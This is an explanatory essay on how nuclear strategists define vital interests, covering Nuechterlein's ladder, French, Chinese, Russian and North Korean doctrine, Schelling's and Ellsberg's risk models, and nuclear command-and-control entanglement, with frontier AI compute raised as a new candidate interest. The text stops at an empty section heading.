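# Vital Interests in Nuclear Strategy and Whether Technological Assets Qualify

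## What strategists mean by a vital interest

In nuclear strategy, a vital interest is one that a state would accept a real risk of nuclear war to protect. The usual example is the country's survival. Governments use the term far more broadly and have applied it to shipping lanes, allies, wars in distant countries and, in the 2025 US National Security Strategy, leadership in artificial intelligence, though they would endanger their own cities for very few of these.

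Critics have long complained that the term is used loosely. Cohen and Douglass (1984), in *Viewpoint*, called "vital interests" a catchword the American government uses to muster support for military adventures, and noted that when an adventure fails, the government asks for support to protect still more vital interests. In the foreword to Roskin (1994), a US Army War College study, the complaint is milder, that the list of national interests "invariably expands". King, in *Flexible National Interests and US Foreign Policy*, wrote that every nation has an "irreducible core" of vital interests, and that people who once counted only survival as vital had since widened the term.

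The term is hard to define partly because scholars and politicians use it differently. Ćurčić, Dragišić and Dabetić, in *Matrix Adaptation for Modern Challenges*, cite the political scientist James Rosenau, who distinguished between scholars' use of "national interest" to explain or judge a foreign policy and politicians' use of it to justify, denounce or propose one. Politicians have little reason to keep the term narrow, but strategists need a narrow definition to work out what would start a nuclear war.

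### Deterrence and what governments leave unsaid

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain. Nuclear weapons made it central to military thought. Bernard Brodie, an American and one of the first civilians to write on nuclear strategy, argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and from then on must be to avert them. For deterrence to work, an adversary needs some idea of which acts would bring retaliation. Nuclear-armed states therefore say publicly when they might use their weapons, and strategists call these statements collectively declaratory policy.

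Most of these statements are deliberately vague about which acts would bring a nuclear response, a practice called calculated ambiguity. France explains the reason for it most plainly. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Disarmament*, Tertrais sets out the French objection to a no-first-use pledge, a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless someone else does so first. A state that believed the promise might conclude that it could safely attack with any other weapon, including chemical and biological ones. Any clear threshold creates the same problem, because an adversary then knows how far it can go.

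Vagueness also carries a risk, since deterrence may fail if an adversary guesses wrong about which interests are vital. French doctrine allows for this with a "nuclear warning", a limited strike meant to restore deterrence against an opponent who has misjudged French resolve or the extent of French vital interests.

The newest candidate for the list is frontier compute, the advanced chips and data centres that developers use to train and run the most capable AI systems. It is an odd candidate because governments don't operate from data centres, and a company can rebuild one. If frontier compute is vital, it must be because of what a state could do with it or what others could do to a state that had lost it.

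### Three senses of "vital"

A government that calls an interest vital may mean only that it ranks the interest highest in a policy document. Such a ranking guides budgets and diplomacy, and takes almost no effort to write. In a second sense, an interest is vital if the government has declared, however vaguely, that an attack on it could bring a nuclear response. In a third, an interest is vital if leaders have shown in a crisis that they will knowingly accept some chance of nuclear war rather than concede it.

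The strict definition falls under the third sense because it concerns what a state would do, and the documents are only evidence of that. An interest can meet this definition even if the state has no plan to use nuclear weapons first. A government that fights a conventional war against a nuclear-armed opponent, knowing that the opponent might escalate, accepts a risk of nuclear war even if it never intends to use a nuclear weapon itself.

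The Vietnam War shows that leaders can rank an interest highly without being willing to use nuclear weapons for it. American leaders stressed the war's importance in official speeches, and the United States fought for years with heavy losses. *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015) quotes at length the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote in 1971 that the United States had tried everything short of taking over the government in Saigon, invading the enemy's sanctuary in North Vietnam, and using nuclear weapons.

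A state can also declare a threshold that others do not believe. During the Cold War, the United States promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. French leaders did not believe it, and Tertrais gives this as the main reason France built its own arsenal. The promise was never tested, so nobody knows whether they were right.

Korea is the opposite case. In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and President Truman sent American troops. At the end of November, after Chinese armies had entered the war, he told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb the year before. Acheson's speech gave no warning that the United States would run such risks over Korea.

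So an official list is weak evidence of which interests a state would or would not defend. A declared threshold is somewhat better evidence, because a government that makes a nuclear threat and then does not carry it out makes its later threats less credible.

### Nuechterlein's ladder

Donald Nuechterlein, an American political scientist, made the best-known attempt to give "vital" a fixed meaning. In *National interests and foreign policy*, Nuechterlein (1976) observed that ministers, strategists and academics all spoke of vital interests as though everyone knew what the words meant, when hardly anyone did. Some scholars wanted to drop the idea of national interest, but he preferred to make it more precise by sorting interests first by kind and then by intensity. His four kinds are defence of the homeland, economic well-being, a favourable world order, and ideology, by which he meant the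 values a state holds important.

Intensity has four levels as well:

- **Survival:** the existence of the state is in jeopardy, from an attack on its territory or the threat of one.
- **Vital:** serious harm is likely unless the state takes strong measures, which may include conventional military force.
- **Major:** events abroad may hurt the state's well-being and call for correction before they grow worse.
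- **Peripheral:** the state itself is safe, though its citizens or companies abroad may suffer.

This scale places "vital" one level lower than a reader of nuclear strategy would expect. In a later book on presidential decisions about foreign wars, Nuechterlein defined the word as "too important to compromise", which implies a willingness to fight, but not necessarily a nuclear war. His survival level is closer to the strict definition. The two levels are hard to separate when both sides have nuclear weapons, because a conventional war over a vital interest might become nuclear. The same interest could therefore meet the strict definition against a nuclear-armed opponent, while the question would never arise against an opponent without nuclear weapons.

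Economic and technological assets face a high bar under this scheme. In a note to the 1976 article, Nuechterlein reasoned that if survival means an immediate and credible threat to a country's existence and form of government, no economic, world-order or ideological issue can qualify, because only national defence involves immediate destruction and none of the others could individually face that kind of threat.

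The argument depends on the words "immediate" and "individually". Suppose the loss of an industry killed nobody this year but left the country unable to defend itself in five years. The danger would not be immediate, however grave it became. An attack on a technology that the armed forces could not operate without would already be a defence matter, even if the technology were labelled economic. Nuechterlein wrote that unless a state can defend its territory and citizens, its other basic interests are unlikely to matter much, and he gave Czechoslovakia in 1938 as the example.

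Assigning an issue to a level on the ladder also takes a subjective judgement, as Ćurčić and colleagues point out, so two analysts can fill in the same matrix differently. Nuechterlein himself defines the national interest in terms of a state's "perceived needs and desires". He tried to discipline the judgement with a checklist, which in the later book has sixteen factors of value, cost and risk. Using a checklist can require an official to show his reasoning, but he still has to judge how much a given loss matters.

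### Brodie on who decides

Brodie took up this problem in *War and Politics* (1973), in a chapter titled "Vital Interests: What Are They and Who Says So?" Zellen traces much of it to a 1971 booklet, in which the title of the corresponding chapter refers to how and by whom such interests are determined. Both titles suggest that vital interests are a matter of someone's judgment rather than plain fact.

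Brodie argued that vital interests are only loosely connected to objective fact. A sovereign state decides for itself what its vital interests are, and its leaders' judgement of the outside world is fallible and biased. On this view, geography and military power limit the choice but do not determine it.

Brodie still thought leaders could be wrong about the interests they chose. The book's central idea, which he took from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is "that the question of why we fight must dominate any consideration of means". Leaders should therefore be ready to ask, even in the middle of a war, whether the interest they chose still justifies the fighting. Brodie was writing as the American effort in Vietnam collapsed, and he thought the United States had failed to ask that question about the war.

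Nuclear weapons made it harder to justify going to war over an interest. In 1982, Jeffrey Porro compared Brodie with his rival Herman Kahn, who had studied how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war. Porro wrote that Brodie, unlike Kahn, was troubled by the question of what political goal could justify the loss of a hundred cities, or even of a "few" million people. Very few of the interests that governments call vital could justify such losses. Leaders therefore can't make an adversary believe an interest is vital just by announcing it, even though Brodie's position seems to let them choose their vital interests. Whether the adversary believes them depends on whether the interest looks worth such losses.

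### French and Chinese lists

France ties the term "vital interest" to nuclear weapons more closely than most countries do. Tertrais quotes the 2008 White Paper, which defines vital interests as the elements of France's identity and existence as a nation-state, in particular its territory, its population and the free exercise of its sovereignty. Anyone who attacked these interests, by whatever means, would suffer "unacceptable damage". In French official language, then, calling an interest vital both ranks its importance and places it under the nuclear deterrent.

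That gives French governments a reason to use the term sparingly, and the 1994 White Paper ranked France's interests in three tiers. Vital interests came first, centered on territory, population and sovereignty. Strategic interests came second, including peace in Europe and its surroundings and the freedom of trade and communications on which the economy depends. Power interests came last. These follow from France's international rank and responsibilities, such as its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The White Paper thus treated trade and communications as important enough to fight for, but not as interests to be protected by nuclear deterrence.

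The boundary of vital interests is not fixed, however. In a January 2006 speech, published in English in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chirac Reasserts French Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2006), President Jacques Chirac repeated the core list but added that vital interests "are not limited to these". Other interests, such as "strategic supplies", might also qualify if an attack on them was grave enough. He said that the president would judge the limit and that uncertainty about it was part of deterrence. What counts as vital therefore depends on the severity of the attack as well as its target, and the president decides after the attack.

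Decarpentrie argues in *French nuclear doctrine* that the content of France's vital interests has long been disputed, even though the formula has stayed the same since the first White Paper in 1972. The emphasis on French territory has weakened and a European element has grown. In 2024 the conservative party Les Républicains introduced a bill to write nuclear deterrence into the defence code and refocus the concept on French territory.

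China's nearest equivalent is "core interests". The 2011 government White Paper *China's Peaceful Development* lists these as state sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the political system and overall social stability, and finally "the basic safeguards for ensuring sustainable economic and social development". The last item is far broader than anything in the French core. A government could easily fit energy, sea lanes or semiconductors under it.

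Yet China has also promised, since its first nuclear test in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Taken at its word, China would use them only in response to a nuclear attack, even if a core interest were threatened. Readers can therefore infer from China's list of core interests what Beijing will not bargain over, but not when it would use nuclear weapons.

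Some core interests may still be vital in the strict sense. If China went to war with the United States over Taiwan, it would risk nuclear war even if it kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Outsiders can only guess whether it would keep that promise if it were losing. The same reasoning does not apply to "economic and social development" as a whole, which is too broad for anyone to say what would count as an attack on it.

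### "Very survival" and "supreme interests" in law

International law has no category of vital interests that would permit nuclear use. It does contain two similar-sounding phrases, which people sometimes cite for claims the phrases don't support.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, answered a question from the General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It found no specific authorisation of such weapons and no comprehensive and universal ban on them. It held that their threat or use would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but said it could not conclude definitively whether this would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State" was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the president's casting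 vote carried it.

The Court's advisory opinion does not bind states, and it leaves open whether a state may use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake, rather than permitting it. The open question is narrow, because a state can lose an industry, a sea route or a technological lead and go on existing. Such a loss would fit only if it threatened the state itself. The words "a State" also do not make clear whether a nuclear power could invoke the survival of an ally. The same test applies to declaratory policy, because the Court reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to carry it out is unlawful too.

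Tertrais notes that President Nicolas Sarkozy adopted the expression "extreme circumstances of self-defense" in 2008 to show that France had not widened the role of its nuclear weapons. The expression is stricter than the French definition of vital interests it accompanies, which includes the free exercise of sovereignty. A country could lose some of that freedom, under blackmail for instance, and still survive.

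The second phrase is in Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and a statement of the events. The clause does not permit the use of nuclear weapons, or settle whether an attack on the interest in question would justify using them.

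The withdrawing state makes the judgement itself, which keeps the standard low in practice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it just before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. The United States relied on the same wording in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it gave notice in December 2001 so that it could build missile defences. It was meeting the terms of an exit clause, not declaring that it would risk nuclear war rather than go without those defences.

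## How much nuclear risk an interest can justify

Hardly any interest is worth a nuclear war with an opponent who can strike back, as Brodie's question about the loss of a hundred cities suggests. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) assumes that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike against an opponent able to retaliate unless its own existence were threatened, because the strike would be suicidal. If "vital" meant "worth a nuclear war", national survival would be almost the only vital interest.

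That list is too short to explain what nuclear powers have done. American governments kept a garrison in West Berlin for decades, knowing that a fight there might turn nuclear. They accepted some chance of a war that they would never have chosen to start over the city. Similarly, a parent who drives a child to a swimming lesson accepts a tiny chance of a fatal crash, but nobody concludes that the lesson is worth the child's life. The strict definition of a vital interest therefore depends on the risk a state would accept.

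### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would ruin both sides. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling proposed a threat that a sane government could carry out, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state takes a step that makes war somewhat more likely, and whether war follows depends partly on accidents and mistakes that neither side fully controls.

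One of his examples is West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany and depended on routes that the Soviet Union could close. Suppose it closed them and the United States sent an armoured column to force its way through. The column could not have defeated the Soviet army in Germany, but the local Soviet commander would have had to let it pass or stop it, and stopping it might have meant shooting. Once soldiers had died, both governments would probably have put their nuclear forces on alert as a precaution. Crews on alert can act faster, and officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe a false alarm. Each government would also have known that the other was ready, and might have feared that waiting meant being struck first.

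Nobody in this sequence has decided to start a nuclear war. The leaders may be trying hard to avoid one, but they are working from incomplete reports, and their decisions may depend on who is in the room. They have also delegated authority to people who may not act as they would have. Schram adds that the fighting itself can go wrong, such as when a soldier misreads a map or one side attacks communications that the other needs to control its nuclear weapons. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate believes its survival is at stake, even if the crisis began over something much smaller.

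Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff. A person on the slope can't tell exactly where he will slip, and if he falls, he will drag down the person roped to him. He can frighten that person by moving further down, even though he doesn't want to fall.

Threatening a risk of war works only if the danger is real. As Schelling pointed out, a government can't just announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops or bringing in new weapons. If the opponent still refuses to back down, a government that created a one-in-twenty risk of nuclear war will probably avoid it, while one that threatened certain war must either start it or show that it was bluffing.

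By the same reasoning, calculated ambiguity has a weakness. A president who says only that he might retaliate keeps the choice for himself, and an opponent may reasonably guess that he would choose not to. Schelling thought it made more sense to keep an enemy guessing about events than about one's own motives. Troops stationed where they could not easily avoid a fight create doubt about events, whatever their government says about its intentions.

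Outsiders can't easily tell afterwards how dangerous a crisis was. Schelling believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, but we can't infer how likely a war was from the fact that none followed.

### Critical risk

The economist Daniel Ellsberg worked out how much risk a threatened party should accept and presented the idea in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. The first lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which the RAND Corporation reissued as Ellsberg (1968), describes a threat that the victim can resist or comply with. If the victim resists, the person making the threat can punish the resistance or accept it.

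Ellsberg's lecture used the example of a recent bank robbery, in which an elderly woman passed a teller a note saying that her glass contained acid and that she would throw it at him unless he handed over the money. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, assigns the teller illustrative losses of 20 for complying, 100 for resisting and being attacked, and zero for resisting without being attacked. With these numbers, he should hand over the money only if he thinks the chance of being attacked for resisting is above one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

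A state in a nuclear crisis faces a similar choice. Let L be the cost of losing the interest and D the cost of nuclear war, both compared with keeping the interest in peace. Conceding costs L for certain. If standing firm always keeps the interest unless war comes, and p is the probability of war, then standing firm costs pD on average. The two choices are equally bad when pD = L, so the critical risk is:

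p = L/D

Standing firm can also fail without a nuclear war. The state may fight a conventional war and lose, or the opponent may simply refuse to give way. Let q be the probability that standing firm succeeds if there is no nuclear war. The state now pays D with probability p, and it pays L with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Setting the total equal to the cost of conceding gives:

pD + (1 − p)(1 − q)L = L

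Rearranging gives the critical risk:

p = qL/(D − (1 − q)L)

If D is 100, L is 10 and standing firm works half the time, the critical risk is 5 divided by 95, or about 5.3%. The table shows the results for a smaller interest and for other chances of success.

| Cost of losing the interest (L), with D = 100 | Success certain without nuclear war (q = 1) | Success likely (q = 0.9) | Success even (q = 0.5) |
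|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Setting D at 100 only fixes the scale. If L is 10, a leader would be indifferent between losing the interest for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war. Analysts can't use the formula to find out how much an interest is worth, but they can use it to work out what follows from a claim about its worth. Under the formula, halving the chance of success roughly halves the risk worth running, so a state has little reason to risk war even for a precious interest if standing firm probably won't save it.

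The p in these formulas is the total chance of nuclear war from now until the crisis ends. A risk of 1% a week adds up to about 9.6% over ten weeks, so a leader who compared only one week's risk with a limit of 10% could easily exceed that limit. Risk a state has already survived no longer counts, since conceding now would not undo it.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) soon applied the same ratio to whether Soviet leaders who feared an American attack would strike first. Here the ratio compares the certain loss from striking first with the uncertain loss from being struck. If they would lose 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck, they would do better to attack once they thought an American strike more than 20% likely. If American weapons could survive and retaliate, so that striking first meant losing 90, the threshold would rise to 90%, and a false alarm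 would be much less likely to start a war.

Other scholars used critical risk to study crises between states. In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing compared the risk a government could tolerate with its estimate of the chance that the opponent would stand firm. Robert Powell, in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), combined critical risk with Schelling's idea. In his models, each side can raise the risk of a disaster that neither would choose, without knowing how much risk the other will bear. A state with more at stake can accept more risk, but it may give way first if it overestimates its opponent's resolve.

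The opponent's critical risk matters as much as one's own. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used this to explain why American threats worked over Cuba in 1962 and failed against North Vietnam a few years later. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba without endangering its regime or its society, so its critical risk was fairly low, and the American threat was believable. North Vietnam would have given in only if it had been much surer that the United States would carry out its threats, and it had less reason to believe them. Ellsberg thought many American officials had misjudged how much was at stake for Hanoi. His explanation fits both cases, though he already knew how they had turned out.

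### How much risk counts as real

Under the formula, any interest with some value has a critical risk above zero. The definition of a vital interest therefore needs a minimum, or even a fishing quota would qualify. Caution can reduce the danger of confronting a nuclear power but can't eliminate it, and the remaining danger sets the minimum. An interest meets this minimum if its critical risk is higher than the risk the state would have to run to defend it.

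In Schram's model, a conventional war can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange, and a longer war leaves more time for accidents. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longer. If the chance of a nuclear exchange were 4.8% in an even contest, his formula would put it at about 1.8% in a war the defender had a 90% chance of winning.

The following comparisons leave out the ordinary costs of fighting, which Schram includes. In the even contest, an interest with an L of 10 would barely be worth defending, because its critical risk is 5.3%. In the more favourable war, it would clearly be worth defending, because its critical risk is 9.1% and the nuclear risk is only 1.8%. An interest with an L of 1 would not be worth defending in either war. Whether an interest is vital in the strict sense therefore depends on the military balance as well as on how bad losing it would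 be.

This gives a government a reason to end a war quickly, even by harsh means. Schram suggests this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. That is possible, but Moscow also had reason to fear that a long revolt would spread to its other satellites.

### Counting only what can still be saved

L includes only what the state can still save by standing firm. Suppose an enemy destroys one of a country's five main ports and threatens the other four. Fighting can't bring back the destroyed port, so its value adds nothing to L. The other four count to the extent that standing firm would protect them. If the enemy can't attack again or doesn't intend to, L may be close to zero even though the damage was enormous.

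An island that the enemy has occupied is different, because the state might recover it. If the state could rebuild a threatened asset, L is the harm from going without it until then, rather than the full value of having it. Losing a port for the two years it would take to replace could still be very harmful if the country could not feed itself in the meantime.

A state that ignores one attack may invite another, so its reputation for resisting can also be part of what is at stake. Reputation counts toward L only to the extent that responding would prevent later harm. Anger about the attack does not raise L, though it may raise the risk a leader is willing to take.

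The rule separates making a threat from carrying it out. A state may have good reason to threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack on its ports, because the threat might prevent the attack. Once the ports are destroyed, retaliating may save nothing. Schelling wrote that the purpose of such threats is "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post". A potential attacker can see this too, and may doubt the threat. A slow attack that the state can still interrupt leaves more to save than a sudden one that destroys everything at once.

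### Is nuclear war too terrible to weigh?

Some people reject the whole calculation because they think nothing belongs on the same scale as nuclear war. Ellsberg's later views support this position. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he came to believe that launching the American or Russian arsenal would kill almost all of humanity. He argued that even without retaliation, the nuclear winter would starve most people in the attacking country within a year.

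A larger D makes fewer interests worth defending. If D were 10,000 instead of 100, an interest with an L of 10 would justify a risk of only 0.1%. But if D were infinite, the critical risk would be zero for everything, including the state's independence. A government would then have to concede anything to an opponent who could make nuclear war even slightly more likely. Yet conceding might bring further demands and another dangerous crisis, so even a government that cared only about preventing nuclear war would have to compare risks.

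The objection does show that the formula leaves out a moral question. Critical risk describes the risk a state would accept, which may be far more than it ought to accept. A government's figure for D may mostly reflect losses to its own country, although people in countries with no part in the dispute would also die. In his paper on Vietnam, Ellsberg asked whether a president has the right to impose such a risk if the public, Congress or allies think it is not worth taking, and he put the burden of proof on the president.

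### Do leaders think this way?

The records of actual crises show officials arguing about risk but seldom calculating it. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. According to Ellsberg, the president's brother Robert preferred a blockade to an attack because it seemed more flexible and had fewer drawbacks, not because he had calculated that it would work. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, wanted an air strike and put the odds against the blockade working at a hundred to one.

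A disagreement that wide makes the formula hard to use. With L at 10 and D at 100, someone who gave the blockade a 90% chance of success would accept a 9.1% risk of nuclear war, while someone who gave it a 1% chance would accept only about 0.1%. Even if they agreed completely about how important the missiles were, one would accept about eighty times as much risk as the other. The formula also compares standing firm with conceding, while Kennedy's advisers were arguing mainly about how to stand firm.

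Schelling accepted that a theory built on rational behaviour might be a good approximation or a caricature. Ellsberg had stronger doubts after Vietnam, where he thought such models had left out so much that their relevance to real crises was "limited and suspect". The Ellsberg paradox, which he published in 1961, also challenges the theory of choice that critical risk relies on. It concerns people who would rather bet on known odds than unknown ones, in ways that theory can't explain. In a nuclear crisis nobody knows the odds, so leaders may be more cautious than the formula suggests.

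Despite these criticisms, the model is still useful for testing an official's claim that an interest is vital, though it can't predict what a frightened president will do in a particular crisis. The claim can be tested because it implies answers to questions about what the country would lose, whether standing firm would prevent the loss, and how much danger that would involve. In his 1960 paper, Ellsberg described his framework as, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions".

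### Limited nuclear use and general war

A single figure for D also does not distinguish one nuclear explosion at sea from the destruction of both countries. If nuclear use might stay limited, a state could rationally accept a higher chance of it.

The model can allow for this by averaging the possible outcomes. Suppose the harm from a limited exchange is 20, the harm from general war is 100, and a limited exchange has a 30% chance of growing into general war. The average harm from nuclear use is then 44. If standing firm would keep an interest with an L of 10 as long as nuclear weapons were not used, the state could accept up to about a 23% chance of nuclear use. If the chance of escalation were 80%, the average harm would be 84 and the critical risk about 12%.

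Strategists have long disagreed about how likely that escalation is. Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, criticised the "firebreak" theory, which held that only a strict line between nuclear and other weapons could prevent escalation. He thought its supporters focused too much on whether that line had been crossed and neglected the enemy's intentions. Schelling was less sure that governments could keep control. He wrote that after a limited nuclear strike, the two sides might reply in kind until the exchange tapered off, or it might explode into all-out war. No war has involved nuclear strikes by both sides, so there is no experience to settle the disagreement. A government confident of keeping nuclear use limited may therefore treat more interests as vital than a less confident one, even if both value the interests equally.

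## Homeland, regime and retaliatory forces

Almost every nuclear-armed state would risk nuclear war to protect its homeland, its government and the nuclear weapons it would use to retaliate. The homeland and the government are direct interests, because losing either would end the state, its people or its leaders' rule. Retaliatory forces are a derived interest. A missile submarine has little value in itself, but an enemy who could sink it might be able to destroy the homeland and the government.

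### A people, a state and a government

Officials often speak of national survival without saying who or what would survive. A large nuclear attack could kill most of a country's people and destroy both the state and its government, so Cold War planners seldom had to distinguish among the three. In other disasters, a people has survived the loss of its state or government. Russia, Prussia and Austria abolished the Polish state in 1795, but the Poles outlived it and founded another in 1918. In 1945 the Allies removed Germany's government and ended its independence for several years, but most Germans survived.

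Nuclear-armed governments have fallen too. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. South Africa's white-minority government secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and lost power in the 1994 election. Neither government faced a foreign invader. Nuclear weapons may deter a foreign attack, but they are no use against an independence movement or an election.

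The people's survival is the clearest vital interest, because nothing can bring back the dead. But a war to protect them might kill them, so risking one makes sense only if giving in would also endanger a great many lives or take away something people value nearly as much. The usual example is independence, because a conquered people, even if alive and well fed, depends on the conqueror's goodwill, and nobody can make the conqueror keep his promises.

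A ruler and his citizens may disagree about whether the government's survival is a vital interest. A dictator who loses power may face prison or death, while his subjects might lose little or even be better off. But if he alone controls the weapons, his view of the loss decides what the state does. The survival of a regime can therefore be vital in the strict sense, which describes the risks the state would take, even if most citizens would refuse to take them. Democracies have less of this problem because they can replace a leader, so the American government, for example, would survive the killing of a president.

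North Korea's 2022 nuclear law ties the leader and the state together unusually closely. *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), a summary by the state news agency KCNA, gives the purpose of the nuclear forces as defending sovereignty, territorial integrity and fundamental interests. The conditions for using them include a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people, according to *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The law also protects the leader himself. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* reports that only Kim Jong Un may decide to use nuclear weapons, but that if an attack endangers his command and control, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately".

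An enemy planning to kill Kim might hope that nobody else could order a launch. The promise of an automatic strike removes that hope if the enemy believes it, but outsiders don't know whether North Korea has a working procedure for carrying it out. Because Kim holds all the authority, an attack on him is also an attack on the retaliatory forces, so his regime qualifies as both a direct and a derived interest. This concentration of authority also makes the arrangement dangerous. *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, includes a warning that these clauses make nuclear use through accident or miscalculation more likely.

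Russia's nuclear principles of November 2024 concern the state rather than its ruler. In the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state". The new wording covers more, because a state can lose territory and still exist. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) treated the change as an attempt to intimidate NATO governments and did not think it made nuclear use in the war in Ukraine more likely.

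### Why the weapons themselves qualify

Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so no enemy could destroy its bombers and then threaten a nuclear attack of its own. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, those bombers became a tempting target. Henry Rowen, an American defence analyst, recounts what followed in his introduction to Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004). Analysts at the RAND Corporation identified the danger in the early 1950s, and one of them, Albert Wohlstetter, made it public in 1959. If each side could destroy the other's weapons on the ground, each would gain by attacking first. The United States responded by putting bombers on high alert, dispersing some missiles in hardened sites and sending others to sea in submarines.

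A state with weapons that can survive an attack has less reason to fire on a false alarm, as Ellsberg's figures for striking first suggested. It can also deter an invader who has no nuclear weapons. Both benefits disappear if an enemy can destroy the arsenal, so protecting it is a derived interest, valued for the benefits it preserves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a devastating attack on a state's homeland would do 100 units of harm, and that losing its submarines would raise the chance of such an attack from 1% to 21%. The submarines' value to the state is then 20% of 100, or 20. If the state also had plenty of mobile missiles, losing the submarines might raise the chance only to 2%, and their value would be 1. By this reckoning, a derived interest can never be worth more than the interest it protects, and it may be worth far less when other weapons can do the same job.

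The value of each weapon in an arsenal also depends on how many others remain. A state with 500 missiles that needs 50 to deter its enemies could lose 100 and be almost as safe as before. If it had only 60 left, losing another 20 might be a disaster.

### Warning satellites and command links

Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike deter an enemy only if someone can order their launch. In the United States, satellites would give the first warning of a nuclear attack and be the preferred means of sending the president's order to respond, according to Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021). Russia uses satellites for similar purposes but seems to rely on them somewhat less. If an enemy destroyed the American satellites, the president might learn of an attack too late, or a submarine crew might never receive its orders. These satellites are vital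 to the extent that retaliation would fail without them.

That extent depends partly on a state's plans. A government that intends to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive needs warning within minutes, while one that intends to absorb the attack and retaliate later can manage with less, as long as enough weapons and some way of giving orders survive. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thought China might be moving towards launching under attack. Acton (2019) wrote in *For Better or for Worse* that if it did, an American strike on its warning systems could make Beijing fear losing its nuclear forces unless it used them. He also noted that the United States had reduced its backup systems after the Cold War to save money, which makes each remaining link harder to replace.

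Many of these systems also have non-nuclear military uses. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses the word "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and non-nuclear forces affect each other, including through shared equipment. American warning satellites can detect a nuclear missile heading for Washington and also help defences intercept conventional missiles in a regional war. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites.

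In a conventional war, each side would therefore have good reason to attack equipment that the other's nuclear forces depend on. Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. Russia might attack American warning satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles could get past defences in Europe, and Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing for nuclear war. Acton (2018) calls this error "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation Through Entanglement*.

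The attack could lead to escalation even if Washington understood its purpose. American war plans include trying to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them all, which requires satellites that help find mobile missiles. Leaders who were losing those satellites might feel they had to act while they still could. Acton wrote in a later preface that he doesn't think such an operation would work against Russia or China. He thinks leaders might be reluctant to give up the option anyway, partly because they might not know how badly it would go.

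More basically, Russia and China fear that the United States could take away their ability to retaliate. Acton and colleagues suggest that if American forces attacked Russian warning satellites, Russia might prepare its long-range missiles for launch at very short notice in case its radars were attacked next.

An attacker could thus threaten a vital interest without intending to or even knowing it. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States tried to prevent this by saying it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Acton considered the threat disproportionate and thought adversaries might dismiss it as bluster. He is probably right if the attack destroys one satellite among several, since most of the system would still work. A threat to respond to the loss of the whole system would be easier to believe.

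The evidence for these dangers comes mostly from war plans and the design of the equipment, since no country has destroyed another's nuclear warning satellites in a war. Radars are a partial exception, because Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in reply, but it had other radars and little reason to think that Ukraine was clearing the way for a nuclear strike.

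### Nuclear states that came under attack

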